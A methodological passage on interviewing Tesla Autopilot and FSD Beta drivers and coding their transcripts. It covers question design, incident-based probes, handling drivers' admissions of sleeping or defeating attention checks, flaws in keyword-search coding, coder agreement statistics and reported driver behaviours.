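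Question 25 also asks about "your hands" without specifying both. Suryana and colleagues quote the answer "I do" as an example of driving with both hands on the wheel, but a one-handed driver could say the same. Another driver answered yes, then explained that it was always at least one hand. The interviewer could have cleared this up by asking "Both?"

Question 24 is a much better way to ask about the same behaviour. It shows pictures of hands on a steering wheel, and drivers pick the closest match for each system and explain their choice. The wording doesn't suggest which picture they ought to pick. Drivers could choose more than one, and some described positions not shown, including steering with the knees. A picture doesn't show how long the hands stay there, so the interviewer still has to ask what changes the position and how often.

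Question 27 is also mostly well designed. It asks how often drivers do various things while the system is on, from "never" to "always". The list begins with harmless items such as talking to passengers and ends with texting, watching videos and sleeping. A driver who would deny sleeping at the wheel if asked a yes-or-no question may admit to doing it "rarely". Oddly, the list of "secondary activities" includes "monitoring the road ahead", which is the driver's main job.

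The 2023 analysis left out question 27, so the 15 drivers it counts under mind wandering and fatigue raised the subject in answer to other questions. A count based on question 27 might well be higher. The same caution applies to everything the analysis took from question 4, which asks about the driver's experience, the benefits and the risks all at once, because a driver who doesn't mention losing manual skill isn't necessarily denying it.

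Three of the weaker questions could become:

| Original question | Trouble | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Are you typically fully attentive and alert at all times?" | Contradicts itself and has an obvious right answer | "On your last drive with Autopilot on, when did you look away from the road for longest? What was the traffic doing?" |
| "Do you typically stay prepared to take corrective actions at all times?" | Asks about an intention and leaves "prepared" undefined | "Think of the last time you took over from Autopilot. Where were your hands and feet when you first noticed something?" |
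| "The current Autopilot does make driving autonomous. Is that correct?" | Depends on what "autonomous" means, and a guess between yes and no is right half the time | "Autopilot is on, and cones close your lane ahead. What will the car do? What makes you think so?" |

The first rewritten question doesn't imply fault, because even a very careful driver has a longest glance away from the road. It misses drivers who stare at the road while thinking about work, so it needs to be paired with a question such as "Was there any part of the drive that you can't remember?"

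The third is modelled on Salehi and colleagues, who asked "What does the car do if" questions about situations such as icy roads, roadworks, emergency vehicles and roundabouts. They followed up with "Why do you think so?" and "Where did you learn this?" Most of the nine drivers knew not to use the systems on ice. But only two correctly said that none of the car's systems could react to roundabouts, intersections and red lights, and four thought that Autopilot could deal with all of them. A general question about whether the car drives itself would probably have missed these mistakes. The researchers had told the drivers to use Autopilot only on the divided highway, so the drivers were inferring how it would behave on city streets rather than describing what they had experienced there.

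Anyone who uses this method needs a separate answer key for each software version, because some of the cars in the Delft interviews stopped at red lights and others did not.

### Asking about one event

Even a well-worded question about what drivers usually do makes them average over hundreds of drives, and their answers tend to make those drives sound more consistent than they were. Asking about one event avoids much of this problem.

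*The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes a method that grew out of the US Army Air Forces' wartime research on selecting aircrew. The interviewer asks about particular occasions that went notably well or badly, and what the person did, rather than how the job normally goes. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues later built the critical decision method on it, to study how experienced people such as fire commanders make decisions under pressure. In their method, the interviewer and the person go over one incident several times. The person tells the story, they work out a timeline together, and the interviewer then asks what the person noticed and considered at each decision, and how things might have gone differently.

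A takeover is a good event to ask drivers to recount because it has a clear beginning and end, usually lasts seconds, and requires the driver to notice something, interpret it and act. Question 15 of the Delft protocol asks drivers to "remember" situations in which they felt unsafe, but then asks for those in which they "typically" feel unsafe, so it ends up asking for generalities. Drivers still gave specific accounts. One told Nordhoff and De Winter about braking at a traffic light the day before, when the car was about to turn across two lanes of oncoming traffic. Another showed the interviewer YouTube recordings of the places he was talking about.

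A study needs a rule for choosing which incident each driver describes. The driver's worst moment is vivid and tests capability near its limit, but it is rare, and the driver may have polished the story by telling it many times. The most recent takeover is less vivid but more likely to resemble ordinary supervision. Interviewers can ask about both, as long as they record which is which. Neither covers the long uneventful stretches, when monitoring is hardest to keep up, so interviewers should also ask about one of these from the same trip.

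Drivers remember a drive better if they are interviewed soon after it. Salehi and colleagues interviewed drivers after they returned the car on Saturday, when Monday's commute was five days old. Experienced Tesla owners may be recalling something from years ago. A phone call within an hour of parking would be better than either, although drivers who expect the call may drive more carefully. Researchers can limit this effect by following each driver for several weeks without announcing which trips they will ask about.

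A sequence of probes for one takeover might run like this:

1. When did you last take over from the system or correct it? Where were you?
2. Please take me through it, from about a minute before until everything was back to normal.
3. What was the first sign that something was wrong? Where were you looking just before that?
4. Where were your hands and feet?
5. What did you think the car was about to do? Had you seen it do that before?
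6. What did you do first? Did the system switch off because of that, or had it already switched itself off?
7. How close were the nearest cars or people when you acted?
8. What would have happened if you had noticed two seconds later?
9. Could you have prevented a crash? If there had been one, who would have been to blame?
10. Now go back ten minutes, to when nothing was happening. What were you doing?

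The interviewer should let the driver finish the second step without interruption, because a question such as "Was your foot on the brake?" can make the driver falsely remember that it was. The third and fourth probes provide evidence about monitoring and readiness. The fifth covers knowledge of the system's limits, and the answer is more convincing than a recited rule because it concerns something the driver had to predict. Drivers are bad at judging seconds and metres after the event, so the answers to the seventh and eighth are rough at best, but they still help to distinguish a driver who stepped in early from one who was lucky. The ninth covers ability and responsibility separately.

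Ten probes take perhaps fifteen minutes, so an interviewer with 78 minutes could cover two takeovers and one quiet drive and still have time for the "what if" questions.

### When a driver admits to something dangerous

One of the Delft drivers had nodded off on long, empty highways and was embarrassed to tell people because they "raised their eyebrows". On a video call, a driver would see if the interviewer reacted the same way. Drivers in these interviews also described hanging weights on the steering wheel, reading email and relying on the car after drinking. Researchers studying human control need to hear about such behaviour, so they need to plan interviews in which drivers will talk about it.

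The plan starts with confidentiality, because a driver's admission could matter in a criminal case or a lawsuit, and an FSD Beta tester might fear losing access to the software. The consent form should state who can see the recording, when the researchers will delete it and when they would have to break confidentiality. Before the first interview, researchers need to find out whether a court could demand the files. If it could, they should not promise complete confidentiality.

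The Delft project had approval from the university's ethics committee and informed consent from participants. Its papers identify drivers only by number, and each driver keeps the same number across papers. This helps anyone checking the analysis, but it also lets a reader collect everything that one driver said about jobs, family, routes and bad habits. The people Tesla had selected included club presidents and YouTubers, so a few such details could identify somebody, as could a description of a single public video. Sensitive quotations are safer without a number, and drivers can leave out exact dates and places when they describe something illegal.

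Wording matters as well. A driver can more easily mention a weight in answer to "What do you do when the reminder to hold the wheel appears?" than to "Have you ever cheated the attention check?", which requires a confession. But "Lots of people doze off with Autopilot on. Have you?" goes too far the other way. It makes dozing sound normal, and might even encourage boasting among enthusiasts who like to show what the car can do. A list with a frequency scale, like question 27, avoids both problems. The Delft drivers already had the questions open on their own screens, so they could have ticked the answer about sleeping without saying it aloud, although the interviewer would then have had less chance to ask about it.

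If a driver says he fell asleep, the interviewer should react as calmly as to a story about changing lanes, then ask what kind of road it was, what woke him, whether the car warned him, and whether it has happened since. Later, the interviewer should ask what he understood Tesla's rules to be at the time. Nordhoff and colleagues did not systematically establish which violations were deliberate. This matters for tracing because a driver who misunderstood the rules needs a different remedy from one who ignored them.

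If a driver admits to sleeping at the wheel, which endangers other people, it is usually better to finish the questions before stepping out of the research role and saying plainly that the system cannot look after a sleeping driver. A lecture in the middle of the interview would probably stop the driver from speaking candidly, and the interviewer would learn nothing about how the car allowed it to happen. The case for correcting the driver at once is that a friendly "thank you, that's very interesting" can sound like approval. Every participant can get the same safety information in writing, so that nobody feels singled out.

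Reporting past incidents to the police or to Tesla would break the promise of confidentiality that led drivers to admit them, and other drivers would soon hear about it on the forums. But the interviewer should act on an immediate danger. If the driver is taking the call at the wheel, the interviewer should end it and rearrange. If he says he is about to drive all night and rely on Autopilot while he dozes, the interviewer should stop collecting data and try to talk him out of it. The research team and its ethics committee should agree beforehand on what to do if he goes anyway, and the consent form should explain this to drivers.

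## Finding and coding the relevant passages

The Delft interviews averaged about 12,200 words, so the 99 that Suryana and colleagues kept total roughly 1.2 million. To use the interviews as evidence, researchers have to transcribe and check the recordings, write a codebook, locate the relevant passages, code them and count the results. Errors in the early steps are the hardest to notice later, because a passage missed in the search is never coded.

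### From recording to transcript

Nordhoff and colleagues transcribed the interviews with Microsoft Teams, compared the text with the audio and made minor corrections. A few errors remained. In the 2025 analysis, Suryana and colleagues quote a driver who recommends being prepared "especially with FSD, better", which was almost certainly "Beta". Another driver is quoted as saying that the car "will break" in heavy traffic, where the word should be "brake".

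A human reader can correct mistakes like these, but a computer searching for "brake" will miss "break". Errors that change the meaning are more dangerous. In the 2024 analysis, Suryana and colleagues quote a driver who felt unsafe when the car sped up to match motorway traffic, "which it doesn't really good job of", and they coded this as a failure of the car. But the driver may have said "does a really good job of", which fits the grammar better and would reverse the code.

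Listening to all 103 recordings again would take about 134 hours. Replaying every coded passage and a sample of the rest is usually enough.

The transcript should also mark where a driver is reading a question aloud. Many drivers read the questions out from their screens, so the transcripts contain words such as "safe", "trust" and "attentive" that the drivers did not choose. One passage that the 2024 study presents as evidence of trust in the car's braking includes a slightly garbled version of the question about whether perceived safety had changed over time.

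Translated interviews need a label too. The 2025 paper reached its 99 interviews by dropping four of the five German ones. The 2024 paper also used 99, but it quotes two of the five German speakers, so it dropped at most three of them. The two papers either left out different people or describe the same step differently. A log listing each interview's language, translator and any reason for exclusion would prevent this confusion.

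Coders should work from the full transcript rather than from edited quotations. Nordhoff and colleagues removed filler words from the quotations they published and sometimes joined sentences from different points in a driver's interview. The edited quotations are easier to read, but a long "uh" before "yes, mostly" is useful evidence about the driver's attention. Joined sentences can also look like a single line of reasoning even if the driver never connected them.

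### Codes from theory and codes from the data

A codebook is a written list of codes, with definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and examples. In deductive coding, researchers take the codes from a theory before reading the transcripts, while in inductive coding they develop them from what the interviewees said.

For the inductive part of their analysis, Nordhoff and colleagues followed Philipp Mayring's work on qualitative content analysis. The coder goes through the text line by line, highlighting and making notes, and decides whether each relevant passage belongs with earlier ones or needs a new category, based on repetition, similarities and differences between passages. As the categories change, the coder reassesses the quotations already assigned.

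Nordhoff and colleagues combined deductive and inductive coding. They took their three main categories from a framework for assessing the safety of new car technology: direct changes to the driving task, indirect changes in drivers' behaviour, and changes in how much and where people travel. They then developed 15 sub-categories from the interviews, such as one-handed driving and loss of driving skill. For tracking, the 2025 study used only deductive codes, which were the pluses and minuses for specification and perceived safety. For tracing, it took the criteria from theory and developed their sub-categories inductively.

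Deductive coding suits a study of human control because the theory already specifies the conditions for control. It can go wrong when researchers define good behaviour too narrowly. A researcher defining "ready to intervene" in advance would probably write "keeps a foot near the brake", and would then code some of the best-prepared drivers as unprepared. Drivers told Nordhoff and colleagues that they kept their right foot over the accelerator because they expected phantom braking and could override it by pressing the accelerator.

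Inductive coding is better for identifying drivers' reasons and behaviour that nobody anticipated, but its categories depend on what drivers choose to talk about. Drivers won't report that they have a false belief about roadworks, for example, so a codebook developed only from the transcripts could easily lack a code for false beliefs.

It makes sense to start a new study with codes for the tracking and tracing criteria, plus an "other" code for passages that seem relevant but fit nowhere else. After about ten interviews, the team can review the passages coded "other", add or split codes, then freeze the codebook and recode the early interviews with it. Without this recoding, a behaviour that got its own code only after the tenth interview will seem absent from the first ten.

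### A sample codebook entry

*I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) has the nearest thing to a codebook for these interviews, a table of 29 sub-categories with a meaning and a list of search words for each. The table has no exclusion rules. For instance, "monitoring" is a search word both for drivers supervising the car and for the cabin camera that watches the driver. These are nearly opposite, so a coder needs a rule to separate them.

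An entry for "looks away from the road" might read:

| Part of the entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Definition | While the automation was on, the driver looked at something other than the road, the traffic, the mirrors or the car's display of its surroundings. |
| Include | Phones, music menus, food, passengers, scenery, however short the glance. |
| Exclude | Thinking about something else with eyes on the road (code "mind wandering"). Closed eyes (code "sleep"). Stories about other Tesla drivers. |
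| Value | Reports it, denies it, or unclear. |
| Also record | Autopilot or FSD Beta, type of road, longest duration in the driver's own words, habit or single event, question being answered. |
| Clear example | "I answered two emails on the way home." |
| Hard case | Watching people in other cars. Include, unless the driver does it to anticipate what those cars will do. |

One hard passage to code came from a driver who, while using Autopilot, spent a lot of time counting how many other drivers were on their phones. He put it at about one in ten. Nordhoff and colleagues coded this as an increase in situational awareness, though it could also be a driver amusing himself while the car drives. Both readings are defensible, but a count of coded passages is meaningless if the coder treats similar passages differently.

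Suppose a driver answers the question about attention like this: "On Autopilot I'm pretty good. If my phone buzzes on the interstate I'll read the message, a couple of seconds. My wife says I stare at the cows. On Beta, never. I don't dare."

| Passage | Value | Details and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm pretty good" | No code | The driver gives a verdict without describing any behaviour. |
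| Reads messages | Reports it | Autopilot, interstate, "a couple of seconds", habit. |
| Stares at cows | Unclear | The driver repeats the claim without confirming it. The interviewer should have asked, "Is she right?" |
| "On Beta, never" | Denies it | FSD Beta. |

The coder keeps the words "a couple of seconds" rather than entering the number two, because the driver did not time the glance. The coder also codes the denial, because otherwise nobody could later tell drivers who denied a behaviour from those who never discussed it.

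### The keyword search

The Delft interviewers had not asked about tracking, so relevant remarks could be anywhere in the transcripts. Suryana and colleagues searched for them by computer, first in the 2024 study and again in 2025 with longer word lists.

To clean the text before searching it, a program splits each transcript into single words, called tokens, and converts them to lower case. It deletes very short words and stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "very" that carry little meaning by themselves. It then reduces words to a base form, so "lanes" becomes "lane". These steps cut a 24-word sample sentence in the 2024 paper to 13 tokens.

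The researchers then choose seed words, whose presence suggests that a passage is relevant. In 2024 the seed for braking was "brake", and the seeds for perceived safety were "safe", "happy", "relax", "comfort" and "glad". When the program finds a seed, it checks whether the 20 tokens starting there also include a seed from the other group. If so, it retrieves the passage for a researcher to read and classify.

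For example, cleaning reduces the invented sentence "When a truck pulls in, it brakes so hard that my wife doesn't feel safe" to *truck, pull, brake, hard, wife, feel, safe*. The program finds "safe" four tokens after "brake" and retrieves the passage. Because cleaning removes "doesn't", the program would also retrieve the passage if the wife did feel safe. This does no harm as long as somebody reads the original sentence, where they should also notice that the wife felt unsafe but the driver may not have.

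In the 2025 study, the researchers extended their lists with GloVe, a set of word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that occur near it in a very large collection of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a program can suggest words related to any seed word. It usefully suggested "accident" and "crash" for "collision", but it also suggested "acceleration" for "braking", because opposites occur in similar sentences.

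Nordhoff and Hagenzieker used the same technique to find 15 more seeds for each sub-category. They also looked through 998 Reddit posts about self-driving cars to learn how ordinary people talk about them. They then discussed the list and dropped seeds that did not apply. Taking words from the forums is a good idea when many of the drivers came from them.

### What the 2024 study found

The first search produced 125 classified instances. Suryana and colleagues asked of each one whether the car had done what the driver wanted, and whether the driver expressed safety, danger, trust or a lack of trust. Adding up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane gives:

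| The driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Half of the instances (63) were about braking. The car did what the driver wanted in 20 of the 23 instances about lane keeping, but in only 3 of the 17 about accelerating. One driver complained that the car would not speed up to blend in with the traffic.

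Suryana and colleagues concluded that tracking usually goes together with perceived safety and trust. Most of the exceptions were drivers who felt safe even when the car did the wrong thing, often because they found it easy to take over or had had many good experiences with it. One driver was an exception in the other direction: they thought Autopilot could probably brake faster than they could but still felt unable to rely on it. Whenever drivers felt unsafe, though, the car had failed to do what they wanted.

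The zero in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Drivers explaining why they felt unsafe will usually describe something the car did wrong, so the same sentence tends to get both codes. The doubtful "doesn't" is also in this row, and if the driver said "does a", the zero becomes a one. The table counts instances rather than drivers, so a few talkative people may account for many of the instances.

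The seeds also affect the balance between the rows, because all five seeds for perceived safety are positive words. The search can find "unsafe" and "uncomfortable" because they contain "safe" and "comfort", but it has no seed for "scary", "nervous" or "terrified". Drivers who used those words were less likely to get into the table, so it probably overstates how often drivers felt safe. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that seed words can miss a point when it is worded differently, and recommend longer lists.

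### What the search misses and what it wrongly finds

The sentences in this table are invented, but the seeds are from the 2024 and 2025 studies.

| A driver says | Looking for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It stopped dead for a shadow. I was terrified." | Braking and perceived safety | Missed, because it contains no seed |
| "Changing lanes feels safe now." | Lane changing and perceived safety | Missed, because the seed is "change" and cleaning leaves "changing" |
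| "I'm keeping my eyes on the road." | Lane departure avoidance | False hit on "keeping" and "road" |
| "In an emergency I grab the steering wheel." | Automatic emergency braking | False hit on "emergency" and "steering" |
| "I rarely brake myself." | Braking and trust | Probably a false hit, because "rarely" contains the trust seed "rely" |

The problem with "changing" appears in the 2024 paper's sample of cleaned text, where "lanes" has become "lane" but "changing" is still "changing". The program, from a free software library called NLTK, treats every word as a noun by default. Several quotations in the paper do contain "changing lanes", so either the actual search was broader than the paper describes or a matching "change" appeared nearby in words cut from the quotations.

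In the earlier study, the researchers deliberately avoided "steer" as a seed because it kept matching "steering wheel". The same phrase caused trouble in 2025, after GloVe returned "steering" as a word related to "braking" and it was added to the list for emergency braking.

The 2024 paper's method is meant to match parts of words, since its worked example finds "safe" inside "unsafe". But doing this for every seed produces false matches. For example, "lane" also matches "airplane", and drivers often compared Autopilot with an aircraft's autopilot.

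At least one false hit seems to have reached the published results. The driver whose camera was blinded by sunlight appears in the 2025 paper under blind spot monitoring. The quotation uses "blind" as a verb, and the driver doesn't mention blind spots or lane changes.

Two of the seed words for blind spot monitoring, "there" and "where", could never have matched anything. They were included because GloVe places them close to "spot", but both are on NLTK's standard list of English stopwords, and the cleaning removes stopwords before the search begins. This was lucky, because the two words would otherwise have matched almost anything.

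The rule for retrieving a passage has a bigger problem, because as printed in both papers it would never retrieve anything. The program sets a threshold equal to the number of seeds on the list, counts how many of those seeds appear in the window, and retrieves the passage if the count is *greater* than the threshold. But the count cannot exceed the number of seeds. With the two seeds "emergency" and "braking", for example, the threshold is 2 and the highest possible count is also 2.

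Changing "greater than" to "at least" would fix the rule for the simple pair but not for the longer lists, because the window would then have to contain every synonym. The verbal description makes more sense. It requires at least one word from each group, such as ("emergency" or "urgent") and ("braking" or "deceleration"). The last line of the printed program also overwrites the stored passage whenever a new one is found, so even with a corrected rule the program would return only the last passage.

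Both studies report plenty of passages, so the program the researchers ran must have differed from the printed one. The findings may be fine, but nobody could reproduce them from the papers. The 2025 paper also says that the 2024 study demonstrated that a 20-token window works well, but the 2024 study only sets the window at 20 tokens, without comparing it with other sizes. Judging by the paper's sample sentence, 20 tokens correspond to about 37 spoken words, which is enough for a driver to change the subject.

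Researchers can test such a search by reading a few transcripts in full. Suppose ten transcripts contain 50 relevant passages, and the search retrieves 60 passages, of which 35 are relevant. Its recall, the share of relevant passages it found, is 70%, and its precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, is 58%. Low recall is a worse problem than low precision, which only wastes the reader's time. The missed passages are likely to be the unusually worded ones, and drivers describing a frightening moment don't keep to the terms used in the manual.

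There is also a case for reading interviews on this scale in full rather than relying on a search. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 1.2 million words in about 80 hours. That is two weeks of dull work, but the interviews took longer. A keyword search afterwards can help find passages the reader overlooked.

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues instead took the answers to particular questions, such as the one about keeping hands on the wheel. This avoids irrelevant keyword matches but misses drivers who covered the point earlier, and the interviewer had encouraged drivers to skip questions they had already answered. Such omissions may be one reason why they counted 13 one-handed drivers in the 2025 study, while Nordhoff and colleagues, who used more of the questions, counted 63 in the same interviews.

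### Checking whether coders agree

A difference as large as 13 against 63 makes it natural to ask whether two people with the same passages and the same codebook would give the same codes. The usual test is to have two coders work through a sample independently. Suppose they code 100 passages for "looks away from the road":

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A says yes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
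| A says no | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

A and B agree on 80 of the 100 passages, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But they would agree on some passages even if they coded at random. A says yes 42% of the time and B 38% of the time, so by chance both would say yes to 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.160 of the passages and no to 0.58 × 0.62 = 0.360. The expected agreement is the sum of the unrounded products, 0.519.

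Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the common rules of thumb, 0.58 is moderate, which is too low for a paper that reports exact numbers of drivers. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, and it would be wider if many passages came from the same few drivers.

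The 20 disagreements are more useful than the figure. If most of A's 12 extra passages are about scenery, the rule on scenery is unclear, and the coders can rewrite it. They then need a fresh sample for the next test, because they have already discussed the old one.

Kappa is especially valuable for rare codes. If two coders check 100 passages for the code "sleep", they might both say yes to 1, both say no to 95, and each say yes to 2 that the other rejects. They agree on 96% of the passages, but kappa is only 0.31 because they agree on just one of the five that either coder marked as "sleep".

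Coders can reach a high kappa and still be wrong. If two coders believe that counting phones in other cars is good supervision, they will both code a driver who does this as supervising well.

### One coder or two

In the analysis by Nordhoff and colleagues, the first author did all the coding, and the authors then discussed how she had assigned the quotations. They argue that inductive work required a single coder because the categories were still emerging as she read. This argument has some merit, since a second person can't apply a category that doesn't exist yet, and someone who has read all the transcripts may understand a remark in interview 80 because of something in interview 12. Qualitative researchers also often regard interpretation as a skilled judgement, and two careful people can judge differently.

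But the argument applies only to developing the categories. Once they exist, the researcher can write them down, and another person can apply them to a sample. A statement that 63 of 103 drivers described driving one-handed is a factual claim about the transcripts, so a second reader should be able to arrive at roughly the same number.

The argument is weaker still for the tracking codes in the 2025 study, because they came from theory before the coding started rather than emerging during it. The researchers seem to accept the point. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker list the lack of a measure of agreement as a limitation, and Suryana and colleagues suggest that future studies use a second coder to make the coding more reliable.

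A reasonable compromise is for one person to develop the codebook and code everything, and for a second to code about 15 of the interviews without seeing the first person's codes. The second coder should also code every passage about sleep, a near-crash or a failed takeover, since a mistake about one of those could change the study's conclusion. It helps if the second coder has no stake in Tesla or in the theory.

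### What to count

Nordhoff and colleagues counted each driver once per sub-category, however often the driver raised the subject. This is sensible, because otherwise one driver who keeps returning to a subject can make it seem common among drivers.

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also used a computer to count how often seed words occurred close together across all the interviews, and took the totals as a sign of how strongly each topic was associated with trust or perceived safety. Words connected with explaining the car's behaviour occurred near safety words 312 times and near trust words 86 times. But the seed words for this topic include "explain" and "describe", and at least one of these is in five of the seven interview questions about safety and only one of the four about trust. The researchers don't mention removing the questions from the transcripts. If they didn't, much of the difference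 may come from drivers reading the questions aloud.

They report that, overall, the topics were more strongly associated with perceived safety than with trust. Their table of search words lists 34 for feeling safe or unsafe and five for trust, so this result was likely whatever the drivers thought. Counts like these can suggest which passages to read, but they are poor evidence of what drivers meant.

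Suryana and colleagues included a sub-category only if at least five drivers mentioned it. This threshold shows that a remark was fairly common, but not that it was important, though they say it "helped validate the relevance and significance" of each sub-category. The rule can easily exclude a rare but dangerous behaviour from the results.

The rule also affects how researchers define their categories. Nordhoff and colleagues have a sub-category called "mind-off and fatigued driving", with 15 drivers, which combines people who daydreamed with people who fell asleep. They quote three drivers who nodded off but don't report how many did in total. If it was only three or four, a separate category for sleep would not have met the threshold, and the behaviour was included only because it was grouped with something milder.

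In the 2025 study, the threshold could have hidden evidence against tracing. Under moral responsibility, Suryana and colleagues report a single sub-category, the 19 drivers who agreed that they must maintain control and responsibility. If one to four drivers had rejected responsibility, the threshold would have excluded them. Suppose 20 drivers gave a usable answer and each had a 10% chance of rejecting responsibility. The probability that five or more would do so is about 4%, so the published table would almost always show only agreement.

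Minority answers to a question about responsibility should appear in the results even if only one driver gave them. For each code, a study can report how many drivers described the behaviour, how many denied it, how many were unclear and how many never discussed it. For example, reporting that 19 drivers described a behaviour, two denied it and 78 did not mention it would be much more informative than reporting only the 19.

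### Using a language model as a coder

A large language model can read a transcript together with the codebook and return a value for each code, along with the words that support it. A whole interview of 12,200 words fits easily into one request to a current model. Unlike a keyword search, the model can recognise that "it stopped dead for a shadow" is about braking even though the phrase contains no seed.

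A language model coding the transcripts should have to give an exact quotation for every code, because these models sometimes produce plausible quotations that nobody said. A simple program can check whether each quotation occurs in the transcript, but a person still has to read it to judge whether it supports the code.

Other errors to look for are specific to these interviews. A model may code a question that the driver read aloud as the driver's own view. It may assign a remark about FSD Beta to Autopilot, especially when the driver switches between them mid-sentence. It may also code an ambiguous answer as if it were clear. If a driver answers "I do" to the question about hands on the wheel, the model should not code this as both hands. The model must be able to use the codebook's "unclear" value, and the instructions should include examples of when to use it.

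Researchers can test the model with the same kappa statistic they use for human coders. Two people code a sample independently, and the model codes it too. If the two people reach a kappa of 0.58 with each other and the model reaches about 0.58 with each of them, the model is doing roughly as well as another human coder, but agreement that low means the codebook probably needs work before anyone uses it. The researchers should write and adjust the model's instructions on some interviews and measure agreement on others, because agreement on the interviews used for tuning will overstate how well the instructions work. Running the same model twice tests only its consistency, since it can make the same mistake both times.

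Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well the model finds rare events, as the sleep example showed. A person should read everything the model flags as dangerous, then a random sample of what it didn't flag. If 1.2 million words make about 10,000 passages, and a reader finds nothing dangerous in 300 unflagged ones, as many as 1% of the unflagged passages could still be dangerous, or about 100 missed passages. This is another reason to have somebody read all the interviews and to use the model as the second coder rather than the only one.

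The transcripts also contain admissions that could harm the drivers who made them. Sending the transcripts to an outside company's model gives that company access to the admissions, so the consent form has to cover it. If it doesn't, researchers can run an open model on their own computers or have people do the coding. Researchers who use a model should record its exact version and the full instructions, because a later version may code the same interview differently.

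## What drivers say about watching the road and taking over

In the 2022 Tesla interviews, Nordhoff and colleagues counted 73 of 103 drivers who said that Autopilot reduced their mental or physical workload. How these drivers used the attention they no longer needed for steering and keeping their distance matters for human control. Some watched the surrounding traffic more closely, some answered email, and a few seem to have done both.

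### Hands, eyes and attention

The table shows how many drivers described each behaviour or effect. A dash means that the study gives no count for that system.

| What drivers described | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less mental or physical work | 73 | – |
| One-handed driving | 63 | 31 |
| Use on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 | – |
| Better awareness of surroundings | 47 | – |
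| Complacency, including eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| Hands-free driving | 21 | 2 |
| Mind-wandering or sleep | 15 | – |
| Greater readiness to take over than with the other system | – | 31 |
| More mental or physical work | – | 25 |
| More stress | – | 19 |

Only about 84 of the drivers had FSD Beta. One-handed driving came up in interviews with about 61% of Autopilot users and 37% of FSD Beta users. Hands-free driving came up with about 20% of Autopilot users and 2% of FSD Beta users.

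One-handed driving is the most common violation and probably the least worrying. Drivers had a practical reason to break Tesla's rule. The attention check in 2022 sensed force on the steering wheel, and drivers complained that two hands could apply enough force to switch Autopilot off by accident. Hands-free driving took more planning. Two drivers who clearly understood the attention check used weights to get past it. One attached a tungsten bar to the wheel with Velcro, and the other filled a purse with pennies until it was heavy enough to pass the check but too light to switch Autopilot off.

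Drivers who looked away from the road did so for very different lengths of time. One took 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email, another looked away for "a couple minutes", and a third claimed to have driven 44 miles without looking up. Accounts of events that required the driver to respond are more informative than these durations. One man was working on a laptop when the car entered a small town, and when the police stopped him, he learned that the speed limit had dropped by 25 miles an hour. Another driver was talking to a passenger when the car ran over a block of Styrofoam that neither of them had seen in time.

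Autopilot didn't cause all of this behaviour. The driver who answered email had previously read the *Wall Street Journal* on his phone while driving a Honda Civic. Interviewers need to ask what drivers did in their previous car so that they don't blame the automation for old habits.

Drivers also made longer trips because driving took less effort. Long-distance driving came up in 44 interviews, and one driver said he could drive for 18 to 20 hours and arrive wide awake. Another nodded off after 17 or 18 hours and decided to take the weight off the wheel. Autopilot may make each hour less tiring but encourage people to drive for more hours than they safely can. One driver said he nodded off with his hands still on the wheel and the car didn't detect it.

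The 48 drivers who used Autopilot where it wasn't meant to be used varied widely in how well they understood its limits. One used it on ordinary streets without realising that it was meant for highways. Another used it in town "all the time" despite knowing that it didn't work very well there. Better instructions might have helped the first driver, but the second already knew about the problem.

### How a driver can be both more aware and complacent

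About the same number of drivers reported better awareness as reported complacency. The totals don't show how many reported both, but some quotations suggest that drivers can describe the same change either way.

One driver said that people who are comfortable with the automation can give more attention to other vehicles and lane lines, and less to the driving software. Nordhoff and colleagues classified this remark as better situational awareness. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker later quoted part of the same answer, including an opening about trust that the earlier paper left out, as an example of complacency. Both classifications are reasonable, because a Level 2 driver has to monitor both the road and the system. Shifting attention from the system to the road helps if another car drifts into the lane, but the driver may be slower to notice that Autopilot is steering badly.

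A driver's attention can also change with experience. The driver who counted phones in other cars had trusted Autopilot too much at first. Then the car hit some road debris, and he realised, "I'm not a passenger." He described being complacent at one time and watching traffic closely at another.

Drivers may also notice more when they look at the road but look at it less often. A driver who isn't busy with steering may see a truck two lanes away, then spend the next minute choosing music. That driver could truthfully answer yes to the question "Are you more aware with Autopilot on?"

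### Relaxed with Autopilot, tense with FSD Beta

Drivers compared FSD Beta to a "drunk toddler" or a student driver. One reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip to work, nearly four per mile. Another estimated that he used 200% of his normal attention with FSD Beta and 80% with Autopilot.

One driver described the difference best. His hands were often in the same place with both systems, but with FSD Beta he gripped the wheel and kept a foot over the accelerator or the brake, depending on whether he expected the car to go too slowly or too fast. This is stronger evidence of supervision than a general claim to be ready to take over, because he had to predict the car's likely mistake to choose a pedal.

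Drivers chose pictures showing how they hold the steering wheel, and could choose more than one. With Autopilot, 48% chose hands at the bottom of the wheel. With FSD Beta, 32% did, and the most common choice was hands at three and nine o'clock, at 42%.

Many drivers also chose when to take on the extra work. One tested FSD Beta at 6:30 on a Sunday morning, when nobody was around. Another unwound in the evening by letting an app pick random addresses in town and looking for situations the car would get wrong. These drivers supervised the car carefully partly because they were volunteer testers, and someone using the same software to get to work might have been less careful.

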